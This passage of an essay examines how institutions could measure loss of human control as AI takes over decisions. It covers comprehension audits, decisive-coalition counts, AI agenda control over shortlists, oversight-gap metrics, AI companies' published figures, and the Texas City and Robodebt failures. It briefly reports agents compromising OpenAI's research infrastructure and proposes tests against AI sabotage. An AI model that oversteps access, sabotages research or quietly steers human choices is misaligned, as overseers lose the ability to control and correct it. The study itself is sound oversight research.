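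Passing such a test would not prove that reviewers use their knowledge in ordinary work. A reviewer might decide all ten claims correctly and still spend the rest of the year approving the AI's recommendations without reading them. The office would have to plant errors in her cases to detect that, and neither test would show whether her manager punishes her for overriding the AI.

### Cost, cramming and blame

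Audits at an AI company would take much more time than the benefits office's exam. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would occupy two auditors full-time for three months, or about 1,000 hours, which is roughly 45 hours per audit. At the same rate, the 90 audits needed for a 99% chance of finding a 5% failure rate would take about 4,000 hours, or two auditors for a year. The company's staff would spend about 150 hours on the pilot, not counting the time needed to introduce the auditors and give them access.

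This would be a small expense for a leading AI company, but few people have the necessary expertise, and many of them already work for the companies they would have to audit. Outside auditors may also hesitate to fail a company that pays them or can withdraw their access. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer that the law require audits and not let companies choose their own auditors. They acknowledge that detailed audits may be hard to extend to less advanced AI research.

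Cramming is harder to prevent. Staff could study the work as soon as they hear about the audit, or get answers secretly from an AI during the meeting. Short notice and follow-up questions should make this difficult, and auditors can compare answers with records from the time of the decision. Some cramming might even be useful, because a team that studies its code thoroughly before an audit understands it better afterwards. But the audit would then overstate how well the company understands the work that nobody has audited. (Whether any test of oversight can survive such pressure is a broader problem.)

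Staff may also fear that the company will use the audits to blame them. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls it a "moral crumple zone" when a person is blamed for a system she could not control. Bodkin and colleagues would forbid disciplinary action after a failed audit and make a senior executive responsible for fixing the problem. These rules would help, but a failed audit could delay a major release, and coworkers would know whose answers had caused the delay. The company could reduce the pressure by scheduling time for understanding. If its targets require engineers to approve more code than they can read, a failed audit should count against the targets.

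### No trials so far

Nobody had tried comprehension audits when Bodkin and colleagues proposed them in October 2026, and no AI company appears to have announced a pilot since. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access similar to employees', but neither has included testing whether staff understand their work in that promise.

In the proposed pilot, failures would have no binding consequences. Two auditors would independently grade each team, and one condition for success would be that they agree on at least 90% of their ratings. This threshold may be too easy to meet, because two auditors who each passed 95% of subjects and chose which ones to fail at random would still agree about 90.5% of the time. The pilot should report how often the auditors agree on the failures, or use a measure that corrects for chance.

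A pilot that found no failures would also be hard to interpret, because either the staff understood their work or the auditors couldn't tell that they didn't. The company could check the auditors by sending a few teams to be examined on contributions they had not worked on, without telling the auditors. Competent auditors should fail most of these teams.

Whether understanding leads to better oversight would remain uncertain. Airports have compared screeners' scores on false images with their ability to find real prohibited items, but there is no such evidence for comprehension audits. A company could plant flaws in its agents' work and see whether teams that passed an audit caught more of them than teams that failed. If the teams that passed did no better, supporters of the results view would have a good argument for spending the auditors' time on something else.

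## The view that the distribution of decisions should be tracked

Override counts, planted errors and comprehension audits cover only people who still have something to review. An institution can do well on all three while moving decisions away from those people.

Suppose that in year four the benefits office stops sending every claim to a reviewer, although its AI still makes 400 errors a month. The AI now decides 8,000 straightforward claims alone and gets 100 of them wrong. Reviewers decide the 2,000 harder claims, which contain the other 300 errors. They have five times as long for each claim and return to their year-one standard. They catch 180 of the 300 errors (60%), miss 120, and wrongly reject 17 of the 1,700 correct recommendations (1%). The office makes 100 + 120 + 17 = 237 wrong decisions a month, fewer than the 256 it made in year one, when the AI was equally faulty.

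The results and the reviewers are good, but people now decide only a fifth of the claims, and no reviewer can catch an error in the rest. If the AI also sorts the claims into straightforward and hard, it controls which ones people see. It could go from deciding 8,000 claims to deciding 9,000 without anyone choosing that. Some people therefore want institutions to track who decides what, and who determines which questions reach a person.

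### Why institutions serve the people they need

The broadest argument for tracking the distribution of decisions concerns whole societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Economies and states also depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

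AI could weaken both. If it does most jobs better and more cheaply than people, strikes lose their force, and companies have less reason to serve workers who have lost their wages. A state that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to listen to its citizens. A company that keeps strict human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, so even managers who dislike the trend come under pressure to follow it. Companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to influence policy, which makes it harder for governments to protect people's jobs or votes.

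All of this could happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying anyone, and the usual figures might improve for a while. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage of "relative disempowerment", in which the economy grows and people get richer in absolute terms while their share of economic decisions shrinks. GDP would then be as misleading as the benefits office's error rate in year two. They therefore call for research to estimate how far disempowerment has gone. One candidate measure is labour's share of US GDP, which they say has stayed at around 60% for over a century. But it measures how much the economy depends on work, and it could fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

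The argument is theoretical and depends on AI outcompeting people in almost every role. The link between usefulness and influence may also be weaker than it implies. Few pensioners work, yet many democracies treat them generously, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those pensioners live in states that still need workers, and that voting rights may be harder to defend once a state needs nobody's labour.

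Their point about dependence is easier to see inside a single institution. Polish job centres needed advisors to interview jobseekers and enter the answers, which gave the advisors a chance to work around the profiling algorithm. If jobseekers had entered their own answers, the advisors would have kept their formal power to override a jobseeker's category but lost their informal influence over it.

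### Counting the groups that can decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) report in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the US research organisation RAND, that there are no widely accepted measures of this kind of erosion. Their model borrows from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. A decisive coalition is a group of decision-makers large enough to settle an outcome whatever the others want. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

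Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also identify three ways AI can reduce human power. An institution can remove people from decisions, give AI systems a part in deciding, or let AI systems shape the options people choose from. They call the last of these agenda control.

Suppose five officials decide by majority vote whether the benefits office should change its procedures. Any three of them can settle the matter, so there are 10 minimal coalitions, all made up entirely of people.

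Now the office gives two AI systems a vote each. A majority is four of the seven votes, and 35 different groups of four voters could form one. Only 5 of those groups are all human, while 20 contain three people and one AI, and 10 contain two people and both AIs. It now takes four officials voting together, rather than three, to win regardless of how the others vote.

The effect on power depends on whether the AIs vote alike, as two copies of the same model often would. If they do, they decide the outcome whenever the five officials split three to two. If each official is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others, this happens in 20 of the 32 possible votes, or 62.5% of the time. Adding the AIs also lowers each official's chance of casting the deciding vote from 37.5% to 25%. The AIs' share of the seats, two of seven (29%), therefore understates their influence.

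Adding more AI seats would eventually let the AIs decide without the officials, though no vote along the way would look like a takeover. With three or four AI votes, the five officials can win without AI support only if they all agree. With five AI votes, the officials can't win without AI support, and with six, the AIs can win without any officials.

| Who decides | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | All-human minimal coalitions |
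|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Three people | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Five people and two AIs | 4 | 35 | 5 |
| Five people, using an AI's shortlist | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| One AI | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second row shows why the share of human members is not enough on its own. If the office abolishes two of the five posts because AI has taken over the officials' preparatory work, every coalition is still human, but two people can now make decisions that used to require three.

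The model's end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. An AI that made every decision alone would fit that description, but so would a human dictator. A committee that can act only by unanimous agreement would fit too, because its one minimal coalition is the whole committee. Anyone using the model as a warning system would therefore also have to check how large the remaining coalition is and who or what belongs to it.

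### When an AI chooses the options

The fourth row of the table is identical to the first, although the officials may have lost most of their power. Suppose the officials ask an AI to narrow 40 possible procedural changes to 3 before they vote. No AI has a vote, and any three officials can still choose among the remaining options.

Suppose all five officials would rank the 40 options in the same order. The AI can get them to choose any option except the two they like least by shortlisting it with two they rank lower. Even the option they rank 38th would win unanimously against the 39th and 40th. A record of the meeting would show that all five agreed.

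This can happen even if the AI isn't scheming. It might favour options that resemble its training data, or discard those whose costs are hard to estimate. Somebody has always had to draw up shortlists, because a committee can't study 40 proposals properly. A good AI might include ideas that the office's own staff would have missed, giving officials more real choice than before. Whether officials have lost control depends partly on whether they can find out what the AI left out.

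In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says that agenda control is the subtlest of the three mechanisms because people never learn about the options an AI has excluded. He says he writes down his own ideas before consulting a model because he expects to accept whatever it gives him. A committee could likewise list a few options before it sees the AI's shortlist.

It could also test the shortlist, which would detect a loss of power that seat counts miss. For a random sample of decisions, someone would add one of the 37 discarded options to the 3 on the list without telling the officials which one it was. If the officials preferred the added option in 2 of 20 trials, or 10%, then on average about 10% of the 37 discarded options, or between 3 and 4, would have beaten everything on the shortlist. Twenty trials would give only a rough estimate, and the officials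 would have to take the same care over all four options.

### The oversight gap in AI research

Companies that develop AI are a natural place to look for such shifts because they increasingly use AI to build new AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of this work as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it gets. The paper distinguishes both from oversight capacity, the available expertise, staff time and tools, because a company may have reviewers and not use them.

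Suppose an AI company's agents propose 1,000 code changes a week, and each needs half an hour of human review, for a total of 500 hours. The company has 400 hours of reviewers' time but uses only 300 of them for review, which leaves a gap of 200 hours. Of those, 100 are due to a shortage of reviewers and 100 to assigning reviewers other work.

A year later the agents make fewer mistakes, so each change needs only 15 minutes of review, but there are 3,000 changes a week, which require 750 hours. The company now uses all 400 of its available hours on review, a third more than before, and the shortfall has still grown to 350 hours. The AI is more reliable and people are doing more oversight, yet a smaller share of the necessary review gets done.

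The 15-minute figure is the weakness of this calculation. People disagree about how much review a change needs, and a company that wants to move quickly will tend to choose a low figure. For this reason, Chan and colleagues don't set an absolute level and instead look at what would raise or lower the need for review. Faster research could raise it by making each decision more consequential. AI could also narrow the gap by freeing researchers from routine work or helping them check results.

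They propose 14 metrics, four of which bear closely on who decides:

- **Use of AI in high-stakes decisions.** Staff would answer a survey each time the company makes a major decision, such as which research to prioritise, whether to begin a large training run or whether to release a model.
- **Researchers' time.** Software would record how many hours people spend on different activities, including oversight.
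- **Defects by level of oversight.** The company would record what share of AI-generated code and analysis turns out to be faulty, separately for work that people reviewed closely, lightly or not at all.
- **Permission lists.** The company would list which actions AI systems may take without human approval, and which need approval or review.

They also propose controlled tests of whether a company's oversight would catch an AI that had instructions to sabotage its research.

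The permission list is probably the best early warning among these, because it changes before the AI does anything new, and it is also one of the easiest to keep. The benefits office could give each type of action a line, such as requesting a missing payslip, paying a claim or refusing one, and record the date and author of every change, though the list would cover only formal permission. In year four, it would have shown that the AI was allowed to refuse claims alone before the AI refused the first one.

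The decision survey covers more of what happens in practice, but people can report only the influence they noticed. An official who chose from an AI's shortlist may sincerely say she made the decision herself. More specific questions would help, such as who first proposed the chosen option and whether anyone considered an option the AI had not suggested.

Defect figures can also mislead. If 3% of closely reviewed changes turn out to be faulty, compared with 2% of unreviewed ones, this is probably because the company sends its riskiest changes to reviewers. The company could learn more by sending a random sample of ordinary changes for close review and comparing their defects with those of other ordinary changes. Chan and colleagues expect this metric to take the most effort, and they recommend reading the metrics together. If AI takes a larger part in high-stakes decisions and its work also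 becomes more faulty, there is more reason to worry than if either happens alone.

### What AI companies publish about themselves

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. In the second quarter of that year, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. These figures measure output, and they would be the same whether engineers kept full control of the work or approved it without understanding it. One employee describes days when everything breaks and they realize they no longer know what they have been doing.

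The same article reports that staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often. Like the fall in staff interventions in late 2025, this could mean better code or less checking.

In another of its tests, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. A separate model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whose choice was better. The best model in November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and the best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Anthropic chose moments when people had done badly, so this doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement overall. But the trend matters for who might decide in future, because on Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, people gain less from deciding for themselves as the proposals they receive improve.

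In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out three things to track: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates computing power. Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, and that AI collaborated on more than 90% of the research.

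The 26% figure is closer to a measure of authority than the amount of code is, since leading a project usually involves making choices, but it still measures a share of work rather than of decisions. Claude could lead a quarter of the work while people decide every important question, or lead a tenth that includes the choices that shape everything else. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing who chose the projects and who could have stopped them. Of the three measurements, the one on oversight of agents bears most directly on human control, because it concerns people's ability to intervene.

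OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports growing use. In mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also says people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

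OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six types of research activity, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. High-level planning made up a minimal share. This is weak evidence that people do the planning, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small units of text that a model produces. Programming takes a lot of text, but a recommendation to abandon a line of research might take one sentence. A company that wants to measure authority should count decisions and weight them by their consequences.

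OpenAI's best evidence of human authority is that people have used it. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training and restored it with more restrictions. It also paused one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. In August it restricted work on its new Astra model for security reasons. The computing power going to Astra-class models in the affected work fell by a further 59.2% the following week, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. People could still stop a particular activity, with some disruption. But the total amount of work in that area hardly changed, so the restriction did not test whether they could slow the company down.

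Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closest to a direct count of who decides what. It analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that people typically make most of the planning decisions (what to do), while Claude makes most of the execution decisions (how to do it). People with more relevant expertise got Claude to do more work per instruction, so handing over execution may be a sign of skill. If Anthropic repeated the analysis regularly, a rise in Claude's share of planning decisions would be a useful warning. The count would also need to separate plans that people devised from plans they chose from Claude's suggestions.

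| Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Over 80% of merged code written by Claude (Anthropic) | Output |
| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday (OpenAI) | Amount of AI activity |
| 26% of research and development led by Claude (Dunya News) | Division of work, and perhaps of decisions |
| Interventions in over half of successful 4–8-hour tasks (OpenAI) | Use of human authority, but also the agents' limitations |
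| Planning and execution decisions in coding sessions (Anthropic) | Authority within individual tasks |
| Temporary halt to some training (OpenAI) | Use of a veto |

Both companies also describe colleagues asking one another for help less often, which none of these figures measures. Some OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance has declined and one team has stopped holding them. An Anthropic employee says that small favours between colleagues used to create "a little mutual awareness", which asking Claude does not. On Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning, this could affect power inside a company, because when researchers need one another's help, more people know what is going on and can object to it.

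Outsiders can verify only part of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks analysing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is again a measure of output. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Figures on who approves what should be less useful to a competitor than research results, so companies would have a weaker excuse for withholding them.

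### Finding out who really decides

A committee with a fixed number of votes is easy to analyse, but few organisations make most of their decisions that way. In the benefits office, one reviewer signs each decision. On paper she is a decisive coalition of one, and this was still true in year two, when she had largely stopped reading the files. A coalition count based on the rulebook would measure her formal authority and miss the loss of human control it is supposed to detect.

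Records of past decisions are also not enough to establish which group is decisive, meaning which would get its way against opposition. Only disagreements show who prevails, and if people and the AI agree on 99.6% of claims, as in year two, the office has just 40 disagreements in 10,000 decisions to learn from. The records may also miss some disagreements, because people may not start an argument they expect to lose.

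Political scientists faced the same difficulty in the 1960s. Robert Dahl studied power in New Haven by tracing who got their way in important local decisions. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that powerful people can also keep an issue from coming up for decision, leaving no decision to trace. An institution that uses AI has one advantage over a city because it can run experiments on the AI's influence.

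The benefits office could take 200 closed claims on which specialists had found the arguments evenly balanced, change the names, and mix them into the reviewers' ordinary work. For each claim, it would choose at random whether the AI appeared to recommend payment or refusal. Suppose reviewers pay 80% of the claims when the AI appears to recommend payment and 30% when it appears to recommend refusal. That difference of 50 percentage points means the recommendation changes the outcome in about half of these claims. The difference would be zero if reviewers ignored the recommendation and 100 points if they always followed it.

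Some influence from the AI is reasonable, since reviewers know that it is usually right. A rise from 50 points to 80 over two years would still show that decisions were shifting from reviewers to the AI, even if every reviewer believed she was deciding for herself. The office would need the same safeguards as for planted errors, so that no test claim led to a payment.

Major decisions are too rare for such experiments, so the institution would have to reconstruct them. An outside investigator could take the ten most important decisions of the past year and ask who raised the question, who drew up the options, who could have blocked the result, and what happened to anyone who tried. The investigator could also search the documents and the AI's logs for options that disappeared before the meeting. Ten cases are too few for a precise statistic, but repeating the exercise each year would show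 whether AI systems were taking over particular steps. RAND is developing what Boudreaux calls "agency audits", which would assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making.

A more basic objection is that delegation need not mean a loss of control. Chan and colleagues compare AI research tools to higher-level programming languages, which let people write more complex software without controlling every instruction to the machine. Hardly anyone thinks programmers lost power when they stopped writing those instructions by hand. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, some people see the use of AI in research as a similarly ordinary extension of existing software. But an official who can neither anticipate an AI's choices nor take the work back has given up more control than a programmer, who can usually predict what a compiler will do with her code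 and can replace the compiler if it fails.

### Choosing a threshold

Even perfect measures wouldn't establish how much of a shift is too much. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider different minimum levels of human participation for different high-stakes areas, such as military applications and critical infrastructure. They also recommend monitoring trends, because individual changes may not look alarming. But a trend alone doesn't determine when to act. If the share of claims that people decide falls by two percentage points a month, each month's figure will look much like the last.

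Writing a threshold down in advance helps only if people can agree on whether the institution has crossed it. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risks of automated research. The nonprofit METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

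Other proposals would set limits on the AI models themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would not cross each limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) welcomes shared measures of this kind and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures only the model, so the proposal would still require a separate measure of how well the people in charge can oversee AI, to establish when a company may proceed.

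A practical way to set a threshold is to ask whether the institution could reverse the change. Boudreaux gives three reasons a loss of human control might become permanent: AI systems in control would have to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected processes would be expensive. An ordinary office can already test for the loss of skills and the expense of removing AI.

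In the two-day shutdown rehearsal described earlier, the benefits office's staff could decide only 200 of the 500 claims that arrived each day, and needed 12 working days to clear the backlog. Now that reviewers handle only the 2,000 harder claims each month, the manager might propose to halve the team. The remaining staff could decide 100 claims a day by hand, so the same rehearsal would leave 800 waiting. If they could clear only 25 extra claims a day, recovery would take 32 working days. The office could limit recovery time to, say, 15 days and reject any reorganisation that would exceed the limit.

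## Do results worsen early enough to give warning?

Planted errors, comprehension audits and shutdown rehearsals all take staff time. An institution could save most of that time if a loss of human control showed up in its results while there was still time to act. People who judge by results expect it to, because if reviewers are useful, errors should rise when they stop doing their job. Others expect errors to rise only when conditions change, as they did in the benefits office, or when a rare failure occurs. The answer depends largely on how often things go wrong and how soon anyone finds out.

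### A refinery with its best injury rate

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without draining any. The gauge showed the level falling while the tower was overfilling, and a separate high-level alarm did not go off. Liquid shot out of a vent stack, formed a cloud of vapour and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

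The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigated the accident and published its findings in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). At the CSB's urging, BP also set up an independent panel, known as the Baker panel after its chairman, former secretary of state James Baker. The panel examined how BP managed safety at all five of its US refineries (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

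BP judged safety mainly by injury rates, such as the rate of injuries serious enough that OSHA requires a record of them. In July 2004, Texas City's managers told a senior executive that this rate was the refinery's "best ever". Six days before the explosion, the refinery's leader told supervisors that its safety performance so far in 2005 might also be its best ever.

Most figures on the plant's condition were getting worse. These figures concern process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases rather than falls and car crashes.

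| Texas City refinery | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks and other releases | 399 | 493 | 607 |
| Process-safety fixes completed (target 90%) | 95% | – | 79% |
| Pressure vessels overdue for inspection | – | 548 | 696 |
| Storage tanks overdue for inspection | 58 | 9 | 342 |
| Relief valves overdue for inspection | 1,191 | 565 | 263 |

The last row shows that the process figures did not all move in the same direction. A manager who looked only at relief valves would have seen steady progress. But the refinery ranked 79th of 82 nationally for the share of time its equipment was available to run, and in 2004 it had a $30 million fire and three deaths.

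The most specific warning came from the tower's startups over the previous five years. The liquid had risen above the range of the gauge in more than three-quarters of them, and had stayed there for over an hour in nearly half. None of these startups ended in an explosion, so they all counted as successes. Operators did not report the high levels, and managers did not look for them in the computer records.

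Managers had several reasons to treat injury rates as evidence about the plant. The Baker panel points out that OSHA required companies to report injuries, so BP could compare itself with its competitors, and it was doing better than average. There was no agreed measure of process safety. Road accidents also caused 70% of BP's employee and contractor deaths in 2003, so attention to personal safety made sense. BP then built injury rates into managers' contracts and workers' bonuses. As reports moved up the company, staff combined the figures from different refineries, which made one bad site harder to see.

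Injury rates mostly count slips, falls and other common accidents. A refinery that explodes once in 20 years has 19 years in which explosions add nothing to its injury rate. Good housekeeping can therefore lower the rate while the pipes corrode. According to the CSB, BP's leaders had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. In this case, the wrong measure of results failed to give a warning and also gave executives a reason to ignore the warnings they had.

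Two points weaken Texas City as an argument against judging by results. First, leaks are results too, and the Baker panel classes them as a lagging indicator. They rose by 52% in two years, so counting the right results would have given some warning. Second, the refinery had other warnings. Its process safety manager had presented the bad figures to senior staff, and its business plan for 2005 included a warning that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months. Better indicators might have made these concerns harder to dismiss, but BP already had enough information to act.

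### Why organisations drift towards accidents

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen had described this kind of decline eight years earlier. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictures an organisation's daily work as movement within a space that has three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the organisation, crossing the second gives its staff more work than they can bear, and crossing the third makes the work unsafe.

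People constantly vary how they work. Managers demand efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier methods to avoid overwork. Both pressures push work towards the boundary of safe operation. Safety campaigns push it back, but only while somebody keeps them going.

Hazardous systems usually have several layers of protection, so the failure of one layer has no visible effect and doesn't warn people to stop before they cross the boundary of safe operation. Rasmussen describes how, before the 1987 Zeebrugge ferry disaster, the people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers, timetable and docking had each made reasonable savings without being able to see how much of the safety margin the others had already used.

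Suppose an AI agent carries out 20,000 tasks a year for a company and proposes something disastrous in one of every 10,000. A human reviewer stops 90% of these proposals, and an automatic check stops 90% of the ones the reviewer misses. The company can expect a disaster about once in 50 years. If the reviewer stops reading, it can expect one every five years, but it still has an 82% chance of getting through the next year without one. The company sees the time saved on review immediately. If a manager then switches off the automatic check, thinking the reviewer will keep disasters down to one every five years, the company can expect two a year.

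Rasmussen proposes making the boundary visible and letting people practise working near it. Adding a safety margin alone may not help, because people tend to use it up. He also treats risk management as a control problem, in which "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel." Disasters are rare, so a manager who measures only disasters rarely gets any data.

Rasmussen's theory fits Texas City well, where budgets were repeatedly cut and repairs postponed. But he drew it from organisations that had suffered disasters, and he did not compare them with similar organisations that stayed safe under the same pressure. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift, which shows that the theory is coherent but not how common drift is. People inside an organisation sometimes notice drift. Many workers at Texas City were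 openly afraid of a catastrophe, although *New Accident Models* describes people in aviation who often do not notice it.

### Robodebt counted its errors as income

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, errors were frequent and victims complained early. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records and, where it had no better information, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. But benefits depended on what the person had actually earned in each fortnight.

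Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income. Averaging would assign her $1,000 in every fortnight. She would seem to have left $13,000 undeclared while on benefits, and the department would demand that she repay benefits. The scheme was therefore most likely to be wrong about people with irregular work, who are common among benefit claimants.

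The department had compared tax records with declared income for years. A mismatch used to prompt staff to review the file by hand, according to Barnoldlaw (2023), a legal blog that reproduces parts of the official inquiry's report. Under Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015 and moved online in September 2016, claimants had to disprove debts themselves by finding old payslips and bank statements. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, letters for some periods had no phone number, and the department hired temporary staff who lacked the expertise to handle the enquiries that followed.

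Robodebt looked successful when judged by the number of debts, their value and the savings the government expected from them. A wrong debt would have looked like an improvement too, because it added to the total recorded as owed to the government. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports a total of $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

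Australia's Robodebt scheme drew legal warnings before it began. LSJ, an Australian legal journal, reports that in January and February 2015 the Department of Social Services told the department designing the scheme that the scheme might need a change in the law. The proposal that later went to Cabinet did not reveal the plan to average incomes, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found the proposal misleading. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, but the government kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019, almost three years after that criticism and nearly five after the first legal warnings. In 2020 it agreed to reduce to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging.

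Supporters of the results view can fairly say that nobody had measured the results. If even one debt in ten was wrong, checking 30 against payslips during the pilots would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one error. The department could have discovered that its method did not work without testing its staff's attention or understanding.

But it had removed the staff who would have discovered that in the course of their work. Their manual reviews of mismatches had also shown how often the data was misleading. An institution that removes human checks may therefore lose both its means of correcting the machine's errors and its measure of how common they are. Random audits can replace that measure, as long as the auditors apply the law rather than the machine's rule. An audit that checked only whether the computer had averaged the income correctly would have found almost nothing wrong.

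The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations, many of them meant to get existing warnings to people who could act on them. It wanted managers to respond to feedback from frontline staff, officials to document the assumptions behind expected savings, and senior officers to hear about important tribunal decisions. It also suggested creating a body to audit automated decisions. Earlier warnings would have done little for Robodebt's victims if the same officials could still have ignored them.

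### What a clean record can prove

An unbiased sample easily reveals failures that happen every day, like Robodebt's, but ruling out rare failures takes much more evidence. A simple calculation shows how much.

Suppose each case has a chance p of a serious failure, and cases are independent. As in the calculation for comprehension audits, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3. If an institution has had no failures in n cases, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is therefore about

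p = 3/n

To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 cases without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Time at 500 cases a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 18 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 50 years |

The same rule applies to years of operation. If a refinery has gone 30 years without a major explosion, that record rules out only a risk above about 10% a year. The refinery may well be far safer than that, but evidence of that would have to come from elsewhere, such as pipe inspections.

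Even these numbers are optimistic, because they are correct only if somebody would notice every failure and failures are independent. If a fault in the AI would affect all 100 claims in a batch, 30,000 claims amount to only 300 independent tests. A clean record would then rule out a fault that affects one batch in 100, but not one that affects one batch in 200.

Finally, conditions must stay the same. An office that handles 500 cases a month and updates its AI every six months sees only 3,000 cases between updates. From those results alone, it can never rule out a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000 for the current system. The count should also restart when the rules change or experienced reviewers leave, although a small update may justify keeping some of the earlier evidence. Good results from when reviewers were alert are weak evidence of the risk after they stop paying attention.

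### When results do detect decline

Hospitals have long used control charts, which engineers invented in the 1920s to monitor factory production. A control chart plots a result such as the complication rate over time, with a line at its usual average and limits three standard deviations above and below. Random variation rarely crosses the limits, so a point outside them is a reason to investigate.

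Suppose a surgical department performs 400 operations a quarter, and 10% of patients have a serious complication. The standard deviation of the quarterly rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points, so limits three standard deviations either side of 10% are 5.5% and 14.5%. If standards slip and the true rate rises to 15%, the chart has nearly a 60% chance of crossing the upper limit in the first quarter and more than an 80% chance within two. The chart can detect the rise without anyone knowing whether the surgeons are tired, badly trained or too reliant on a machine.

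The London heart surgeon Marc de Leval applied a related method to his own work in the 1990s. After a run of deaths in a series of 104 operations on newborn babies, he used a running total of failures to test whether the cause was bad luck or a decline in his performance. He retrained with another surgeon, and his results recovered. He also found it useful to count near misses, in which the baby survived but had to go back on the heart-lung machine.

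A randomised trial by Duclos and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2020) provides stronger evidence that watching results can help. Of 40 French surgical departments, 20 received control charts of their own patients' outcomes. Their rate of deaths and other major adverse events fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the other 20, or about one fewer event for every 114 patients. The surgical teams also met regularly to discuss the charts, so the charts alone may not have caused the improvement. Still, measuring results led the teams to act.

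Control charts work much less well for rare events. Suppose the same department also has one unexpected death per 1,000 operations and the risk doubles. The expected number of deaths per quarter would rise from 0.4 to 0.8, but the chart would raise an alarm only after three in a single quarter. The chance of that is about 5% each quarter, so the alarm would take five years on average. More sensitive charts that accumulate evidence over time would do better, but they still can't detect the increased risk until deaths have occurred.

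Even a quick warning comes after some harm has occurred. In the first example, the department would have about 20 extra complications in each quarter before anyone responded. A leading indicator could help prevent some of these if it predicted them.

### Have leading indicators predicted major accidents?

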